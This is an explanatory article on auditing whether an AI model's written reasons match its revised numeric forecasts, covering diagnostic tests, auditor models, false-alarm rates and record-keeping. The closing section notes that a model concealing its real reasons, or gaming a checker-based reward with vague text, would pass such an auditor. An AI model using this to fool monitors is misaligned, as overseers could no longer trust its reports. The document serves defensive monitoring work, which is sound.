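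An experiment on forecasts should record both whether the model changes its number and whether it notices the error inserted into the rationale. A model that keeps its 60% forecast after reading the altered rationale may have ignored the text, or it may have noticed the error and rejected the rationale. The experiment can't show how the original call reached its answer, because a separate call read the altered text.

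*The Answer Is Not the State* (2026) transplants a rationale within a single reply, using diffusion language models, which start with masked text and fill it in over many steps. Partway through, the researchers replace the rationale with one from another run, mask the decision again and let the model finish. That run may have been given the same evidence, opposite evidence or none. As controls, they shuffle the words of the transplanted rationale or mask it completely. If the original wording changes the decision and the shuffled version doesn't, the meaning of the text probably matters, not just the words it contains.

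When an ordinary model writes its reasons before its number, an experimenter can replace those reasons with a different rationale, with any numbers removed, and have the model write only the number.

### What each cause predicts

The five tests in the table keep the question and evidence the same. The table's entries are predictions that follow from how each cause works, not experimental results.

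| Test | Revision instability | Loss in translating words to a scale | Hand-off failure | Post-hoc rationalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask afresh many times | Numbers vary widely | The same gap between words and number recurs | The trace's conclusion is stable, but the reply sometimes differs | The number is stable while the reasons vary |
| Swap the order of number and text | The number still varies | The gap remains | The failure disappears when the number comes first | The number stays the same, and the text fits it better when the number comes first |
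| Hide the earlier answer | The number changes more often | The gap remains | Fewer failures, if the model was copying the earlier number | The reasons change, if they were defending the earlier number |
| Have another reader infer the number from the text alone | The reader's number is near the average of fresh answers | The reader's number is off in a consistent direction | The reader finds a different, definite number | The reader finds the number the model gave |
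| Transplant a different rationale | The number varies with either rationale | The number moves the right way by the wrong amount | The number usually follows the new rationale, with occasional failures | The number stays the same |

No single row is decisive. If the number stays the same after a transplant, the model may have already chosen it, or the evidence in the prompt may support it regardless of the rationale. If the number changes to match the transplanted rationale, the original rationale could still be a rationalisation, because a model can follow text that it reads even if it reached its original answer another way, as Garcia's results illustrate.

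Few of these predictions have direct evidence from revised numbers. Tao and colleagues tested the instability prediction about asking afresh by comparing revised film ratings with fresh ones. Their fresh condition removed both the earlier rating and the request to reconsider, so it can't isolate the effect of hiding the rating. Kumaran and colleagues isolated that effect, but on questions with two options.

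Li and colleagues' word problems test the hand-off prediction for another reader, although only 25 answers changed. The closest evidence on transplants is Cui and colleagues' experiment with altered calculations. It bears on hand-off failures, but it changed digits rather than replacing a whole rationale.

None of these studies used revised numbers to test the other predictions, which include all those for translation and rationalisation and the whole row on swapping the order. Zhang and colleagues swapped the order, but only for first judgements. Tapwal and colleagues studied revised judgements, but these were choices between summaries, not numbers.

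### An invented example with 1,000 revisions

Suppose a company has a model revise 1,000 forecasts after new evidence, and an auditor model flags 80 mismatches. As a control, the company asks the model the same 1,000 questions from scratch, with all the evidence in the first prompt, and the auditor flags 50 mismatches.

The difference is 30 mismatches, or 3 percentage points. Its standard error is about 1.1 points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 8 to 52 extra mismatches per 1,000. If the questions are independent, chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. If the company had asked 100 questions ten times each, the interval would probably be wider.

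The 30 extra mismatches after revision suggest that something about revising makes mismatches more common. They don't show which of the 80 mismatches revision caused, or even how many, because it might have created 50 and prevented 20. The control's 50 mismatches may not be random noise, because translation errors and hand-off failures can also occur in first answers.

The comparison is also slightly unfair because a fresh reply has no earlier number or rationale, so it can't move in the wrong direction or repeat stale text. If 25 of the 80 mismatches were of those kinds, the comparable figures would be 55 for revisions and 50 for fresh replies, a difference that could easily be due to chance, though the 25 would still be real faults. The auditor could also raise more false alarms on revisions, perhaps because their explanations are longer.

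The company should next have another reader infer a number or range from each of the 130 flagged texts, with the model's final number removed. If the text compares the new forecast with an earlier one, the reader also needs the earlier number. This test can sort individual replies, whereas hiding the earlier answer would mainly show how the total changes. The company should also collect about ten fresh answers to each flagged question, so that it can compare the reader's number with their average. The results might look like this:

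| What the reader finds | Revisions | Control | Excess | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The text supports the model's number | 12 | 10 | 2 | False alarm |
| The text settles on a different number | 22 | 8 | 14 | Hand-off failure |
| The text supports a number near the fresh average | 16 | 4 | 12 | Revision instability |
| The text differs from both the model's number and the fresh average, in a consistent direction | 30 | 28 | 2 | Loss in translation |

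Translation causes the most mismatches in this example, but it causes hardly any more after revision than before. Telling the model what percentage range each phrase should cover might reduce the total number of mismatches, but would do little about the increase after revision. To find out what caused the extra hand-off failures, the company could hide the earlier answers and run the revisions again. If most of those failures disappeared, the model had probably been copying its old numbers.

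The 920 revisions without a flagged mismatch could still contain rationalised reasons. To look for them, the company would have to sample those replies and either swap the order of the number and the text or replace the rationales with different ones.

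## Detecting mismatches automatically

In the invented example, an auditor model flagged 80 of the 1,000 revisions before anyone looked into the causes of the mismatches. To check every revision this way, a company has to decide what to store, what the auditor can see, and how large a disagreement must be to get flagged.

### A checking procedure

The following procedure combines steps that researchers have mostly tested separately and on other tasks:

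1. Store the number and the text of both the original answer and the revision, with the prompt that produced each.
2. Extract both numbers with a program. Set aside any reply in which the program can't tell which number is final.
3. Delete the new number from the revised text. Give the rest to an auditor model together with the old number, and ask which way the forecast should move and what range the text supports.
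4. Compare the new number with that direction and range.
5. Ask the question afresh several times, with all the evidence in one prompt. Use the spread of the answers to decide how far outside the range a number must fall before it counts as a mismatch.
6. Pass the flagged cases on for a closer look.

The auditor needs the old number to interpret phrases like "more likely", but seeing the new one could bias its judgment. Other numbers in the trace, such as a conclusion of 70%, should stay.

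*Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026) uses a similar step to test possible explanations for students' wrong answers in mathematics. It hides the final answer and has a model continue the reasoning to see whether the model reaches the same wrong answer. The prompt tells the model to follow the student's logic without correcting it, and the paper separately counts the cases where the model corrects the mistake anyway. An auditor could make the same error by giving its own opinion of the tram line instead of the range the text supports.

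The auditor should probably check one revision per call. When Zhang and colleagues had a small grading model judge all the criteria for an answer in a single call, its critiques supported its verdicts much less often. The results for a larger model were mixed.

For the tram forecast, the company has stored the original 60% with its reasons, and the revised 55% with the sentence "The endorsement makes approval slightly more likely." The auditor receives the 60% and the sentence. It reports that the forecast should rise to between 60% and 77%, using the 12-point tolerance from earlier. The revised forecast is below 60%, so it fails the direction check and the checker flags it.

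The fresh answers matter more when checking the size of a change. If they have a standard deviation of 6 points, about 95% of them fall within 12 points of their average. Combining those 12 points with the 12-point tolerance gives √(12² + 12²), or about 17 points. This raises the upper limit from 77% to 82%, so a revised forecast of 80% would now pass, but one of 85% would still fail.

The direction check still has no margin, but the company can use the spread to decide which flags to look at first. A fall to 35% is much less likely to be due to chance than a fall to 55%.

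### How well auditor models find faults

The closest published test is in *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (Santano, 2026). Santano's scanner uses Claude Opus 4.6 to read transcripts of AI safety tests and judge whether each answer follows from the reasoning before it. Santano tested it on 60 transcripts, after editing a fault into more than half of them.

The scanner found 71% of the faults (its recall), and 96% of its flags were right (its precision). It found three-quarters of the cases where the answer differed from the reasoning's conclusion, which is the fault most like a hand-off failure. It correctly identified none of the five cases where the reasoning contradicted itself. Recall depended a lot on the model. With the same prompt, it was 63% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 39% for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

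These figures are approximate. Santano revised the scanner many times and chose its model based on results on these transcripts, so it may do worse on new ones. The results for individual categories are also hard to reconcile with a recall of 71%, because they imply that almost no faulty transcript passed as consistent.

The scanner flagged between 0% and 26% of unedited transcripts from three other models, depending on the model and the test. Most of these flags were for reasoning that was missing or too thin to have produced the answer. This leaves an auditor little to compare with the answer, so a monitor should record these cases as "cannot tell" rather than as mismatches. The 26% was for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which supplied only a summary of its reasoning, so the full reasoning may have been adequate even where the summary was thin.

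At least one flag looks like a false alarm. When gpt-oss-120b was asked whether to speed up drilling that might kill alien organisms, its trace included the option of offering some general guidance but ended with a plan for "a brief refusal", which the model then gave. The scanner flagged the reply with high confidence because the general guidance was missing.

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested how well six models find flaws in explanations of moral judgements about scenes in pictures. They took sound explanations and removed a necessary step, added a contradiction or made up a detail. The models found 70% to 94% of the contradictions and 50% to 88% of the made-up details, but only 30% to 68% of the omissions.

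For omissions, the result depended heavily on the prompt:

| Prompt | Omissions caught | False alarms on sound explanations |
|---|---|---|
| General question about errors | 31% | 20% |
| List of error types | 79% | 20% |
| Specific question about missing steps | 90% | 50% |

The general question did little better than chance, since flagging 20% of all explanations at random would catch 20% of the omissions. Repeating the call would not have helped much either. When the verifier was called five times per explanation, it missed 58% of the omissions all five times, though it caught every contradiction each time.

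An auditor has a good chance of noticing when a forecast falls but the text includes the words "more likely", because this looks like a contradiction. Omissions can be harder to notice. For example, a forecast might fall because of a funding delay, while the text mentions only that the committee endorsed the plan. If the text doesn't explain how the endorsement affects the chances, the auditor may find nothing wrong.

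Santano's scanner may have done worse on contradictions because the examples were too subtle, as Santano suggests. Park and colleagues, by contrast, made one local edit to an otherwise sound explanation.

Neither study asked a model to infer a number from text, but Lu (2026) did in *From peer review nuances to best practices*. Four models read reviews of scientific papers and predicted each reviewer's overall score. Between 64% and 79% of their predictions were within half a point.

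Always guessing the most common score would have come within half a point 71% of the time. On a measure that penalises large errors more heavily, only one of the four models beat this constant guess. If most of a company's forecasts are between 50% and 70%, even a poor auditor will often seem right, so the company should compare its auditor with a program that guesses the most common number without reading the text.

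### A composite score and a detector that watches the trace

Shukla, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models*, propose a broader check for mathematical reasoning, which doesn't require the correct answer. Their Reasoning-Answer Faithfulness Score has four components:

| Component | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Step validity | How likely each step is to be correct, according to a verifier |
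| Support for the answer | Whether the answer follows from the reasoning, and whether it changes as expected after edits to key steps |
| Answer consensus | How far 16 newly sampled answers agree |
| Reasoning stability | How similar the reasoning is among samples that reach the most common answer |

Each component s<sub>m</sub> runs from 0 to 1 and has a weight w<sub>m</sub>, with the weights adding up to 1. Apart from a tiny constant that avoids taking the logarithm of zero, the score is a weighted geometric mean:

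RAFS = 100 × exp(Σ w<sub>m</sub> log s<sub>m</sub>).

With equal weights, components of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 give a score of about 52, whereas an ordinary average would give 70. The formula keeps strong results on three components from hiding a failure on the fourth.

Shukla and colleagues have no validation results yet. They plan a small pilot and then a study of 2,400 responses labelled by people, and their results table has the word "planned" in place of figures.

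The score's components could still help with diagnosis. If the steps look sound and support the answer but fresh answers vary, Shukla and colleagues suspect an error in producing or extracting the final answer. If fresh answers agree but the steps are weak, the answer may be right for reasons that the text doesn't give. The score counts 60% and 65% as different answers, so using it on forecasts would require a new definition of consensus.

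The full score also requires many more tokens than the original answer, 12 to 25 times as many by Shukla and colleagues' estimate. It can be computed only if at least two of the edits to key steps pass a set of checks. If each edit has a 55% chance of passing, trying three edits leaves about 43% of replies without a score, and trying five leaves about 13%.

Another approach is to look at how the reasoning is organised, without checking whether each step is right. In *The Tell-Tale Trace*, Sourav and Balwani (2026) studied logic puzzles in which a model must decide whether any assignment of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions. A program labelled each sentence of the reasoning by its function, such as planning, checking or backtracking. A detector then looked for patterns that were unusual for that model, such as checking repeatedly or moving to the final answer early.

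Sourav and Balwani's detector flagged 80.2% of Llama3-8B's wrong answers, typically 23 sentences before the model gave them. It flagged 78.2% for OLMo2-13B but only 35.7% for Llama3-70B. The paper reports no false-alarm rates, so we can't tell from these figures how useful the detector would be. It also detects wrong answers rather than mismatches between a model's number and its written reasons, so a model that reasons badly to a wrong conclusion and reports it accurately should trigger this detector but not a consistency check.

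### Why most flags can be false

If mismatches are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false flags than true ones. Suppose a company checks 10,000 revisions and 2% of them, or 200, contain a mismatch. A detector that catches 80% of mismatches finds 160 and misses 40. If it also flags 5% of the other 9,800 revisions, it adds 490 false flags. Only 160 of its 650 flags, or about 25%, are correct.

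The next table compares this hypothetical detector with one that has the rates Park and colleagues measured for omissions. Their task was different, so the rows using their rates are only illustrative.

| Detector | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented: 80% caught, 5% false alarms | 160 | 490 | 25% |
| List of error types: 79% caught, 20% false alarms | 158 | 1,960 | 7% |
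| Question about missing steps: 90% caught, 50% false alarms | 180 | 4,900 | 4% |

The prompt that catches the most faults is the least useful here. For half of its flags to be right, the hypothetical detector would need a false-alarm rate of about 1.6%. The share of flags that are right also depends on how common mismatches are. If 10% of revisions had one, the unchanged detector would produce 800 true flags and 450 false ones, so 64% of its flags would be right.

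This is why Santano's 96% precision wouldn't carry over to ordinary use. More than half of those transcripts were faulty, and the scanner seems to have wrongly flagged one of the twenty-odd sound ones. If the true false-alarm rate were 4%, the scanner would produce 142 true flags and 392 false ones in the company's 10,000 revisions, a precision of 27%. One false alarm is also far too few to estimate the rate.

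The company would have to measure the rate on its own data. To estimate a rate near 5% to within one percentage point, it would need about 1,800 revisions that people had already judged sound.

Sending every flag to a second auditor with the same error rates would leave 128 true flags and about 25 false ones, so 84% would be right. This assumes the two auditors' mistakes are unrelated, which is probably false, because a rationale that is ambiguous to one model is likely to be ambiguous to another.

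### Mismatches created by bad records

Some flags come from the database rather than the model. Lu's study of peer review shows how. Reviewers of scientific papers write a report and give a score, then may change the score after the authors respond. The overall score changed in 29.7% of 3,006 reviews from a 2025 language-technology conference that kept every version.

Reviewers do not always update their text when they change a score. For some conferences, the new score may overwrite the old one, so a dataset can pair the original text with the revised score. An auditor that reads a harsh review beside a raised score may be right that they disagree, but the original score may have fitted the text well.

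A checker that allowed half a point either way would miss most of these errors, because the score changed by half a point in 24.2% of the reviews and by more in only 5.5%. The errors also don't always reduce agreement. When Lu paired the original reviews with the revised scores, three of the four models appeared to predict scores better than before. The model that appeared best also changed, from Qwen3.5-27B to the smaller Qwen3.5-9B.

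The tram forecast could have the same problem if a database replaces 60% with 75% but keeps the original rationale. The record would then look as if the model gave stale reasons, even if it wrote new ones. To avoid this, the company should save each reply whole, with its own identifier, and never overwrite it. It should also check the stored reply before sending anyone a stale-text flag.

### Recording why each forecast changed

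A structured record can make auditing easier by linking each change in the number to a particular piece of evidence. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes BLF, a forecasting system that keeps a probability together with a structured summary of the evidence.

In *ALPHABET*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) adapted BLF as a comparison for their own forecasting agent, AlphaBet. Their version gives every search result or other observation an identifier, such as OBS-000001. They prompt the model to cite each new observation when it next updates its forecast, and to explain how the observation changes the forecast or why it doesn't.

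If the tram model kept such a record, one entry might show the model citing the committee's endorsement as evidence for approval while lowering its probability from 60% to 55%. An auditor could then find the step where the words and the number diverged without searching a long trace.

The prompt calls this tracking a "soft audit". Citing an identifier records that the model declared it had reviewed the observation, but doesn't prove that the observation affected the number.

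AlphaBet keeps a different record, a notebook, only when it carries notes from one forecast date to the next. For each fact, the notebook lists the outcomes that the fact supports and those it makes less likely. When later evidence overrides a fact, the model marks the old entry as superseded instead of deleting it. A simple program could use these entries to flag a forecast that fell even though every new fact supported the event.

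The notebook also contains the model's probabilities, and during training AlphaBet loses part of its reward if they don't exactly match its final answer. This should discourage copying errors, but the reward doesn't depend on whether the listed facts justify the probabilities. A notebook full of evidence for approval would pass the check if both it and the answer gave 55%.

Processing after the model's reply can create a new mismatch between the number and the rationale. Ye and colleagues' version of BLF raises any yes-or-no forecast below 5% to 5% and lowers any above 95% to 95%. It also averages four separate runs. If those runs gave 45%, 55%, 65% and 75%, the published forecast would be 60%, and none of the four rationales would have been written for it. A checker should compare each rationale with the number from the same run, before that number is adjusted or averaged.

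### What to do with a flagged forecast

The easiest response is to ask the question again in a new conversation, with all the evidence but without the earlier answers. Suppose the company does this ten times for the tram forecast. If the new answers cluster around 70%, the 55% was probably a one-off, and the company can use the average of the new answers. If they cluster around 55%, the number is stable and the rationale may have left something out, so a person should read the rationale.

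Asking a model again from scratch won't correct an error that it makes consistently. Sourav and Balwani took 52 unsolvable puzzles that Llama3-70B had called solvable. When they told the model that its answer might be wrong and asked it to start again, it corrected only 6. When the prompt described how to prove that no solution exists, the model corrected 44. However, that prompt also mentioned that the puzzle might be unsolvable, as all 52 were, so the hint may account for some of the improvement.

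If the fresh answers vary widely, the company could report a range, such as 50% to 75%. This is more honest than choosing one number that its reasons don't support, but the range covers only the variation between runs. A model that always reads the scale backwards could give a narrow range that is entirely wrong.

Shukla and colleagues propose keeping the reasoning and correcting only the number when the steps are sound but the final answers vary. They have not tested this, and making answers match their traces did more harm than good in the pushback experiments. The correction is safest when a program can check the result, as with the triangle whose area is 24.

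Human review is the slowest option. At five minutes per case, the 650 flags in the earlier example would take about 54 hours. Reviewers also make mistakes. In Park and colleagues' study, 800 crowdworkers each read one explanation. They reported an error in 69% of the explanations with a contradiction, 39% of those with an omission and 15.5% of the sound ones.

If reviewers judged the 650 flags as accurately as the crowdworkers judged contradictions, they would confirm about 110 of the 160 real mismatches and 76 of the 490 false flags. About 59% of the confirmed flags would be real mismatches, compared with 25% of all the flags, but the reviewers would dismiss about 50 real mismatches. Trained reviewers might do better.

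The wording and the verdict can also influence reviewers. The crowdworkers reported errors in 50% of explanations with hedged wording and 41% of those with confident wording. Crowdworkers who agreed with the verdict were less likely to report an error. A company could hide the new forecast from its reviewers too, and ask them what number the text supports.

In interviews for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), people who tried to diagnose errors in models' reasoning found long traces overwhelming and had trouble following self-corrections. One participant wanted a tool that would check each step and flag possible errors. Reviewers would probably benefit from seeing the flagged sentence and the old and new numbers first, with the full trace available if they need it.

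### Mismatches and causes that the checker misses

A rationale that fits its number passes the check no matter how the model chose the number, so the checker misses most post-hoc rationalisation. Evidence locking, which requires a model to write its notes before it scores, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

Text written after a model has settled on an answer can also look like ordinary reasoning. In their study of performative traces, Li and colleagues replaced the text of steps that their detectors had flagged as this kind of filler. Accuracy changed by only 0.2 percentage points, while replacing other steps lowered it more. An auditor that reads only the text cannot run such a test. A model that deliberately concealed its real reasons would also pass such an auditor's check, as long as the reasons it wrote fitted its number.

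The auditor may not have the full trace. Santano received no reasoning from GPT-5.4 with the default settings and found that other settings would provide only a summary. If the full trace ends at 70% and the reply gives 60%, a summary that leaves out the 70% hides the hand-off failure. A summary can also create a false mismatch by including an idea that the model later rejected.

Using the checker's verdict as a training reward could make the verdict less informative. The model is meant to earn the reward by giving a number that follows from its reasons, but it could also learn to write reasons that suit whatever number it gives. Shukla and colleagues warn of this kind of gaming and recommend regular audits with new kinds of edits and independent human labels.

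A model could also pass by writing vaguely. "Approval remains plausible" could fit almost any forecast from 40% to 75%, so the model's number would rarely fall outside the auditor's range. A company that trains on the checker's verdict should therefore record how wide the auditor's ranges are. If flags become rarer while the ranges get wider, the model is probably writing vaguer reasons.
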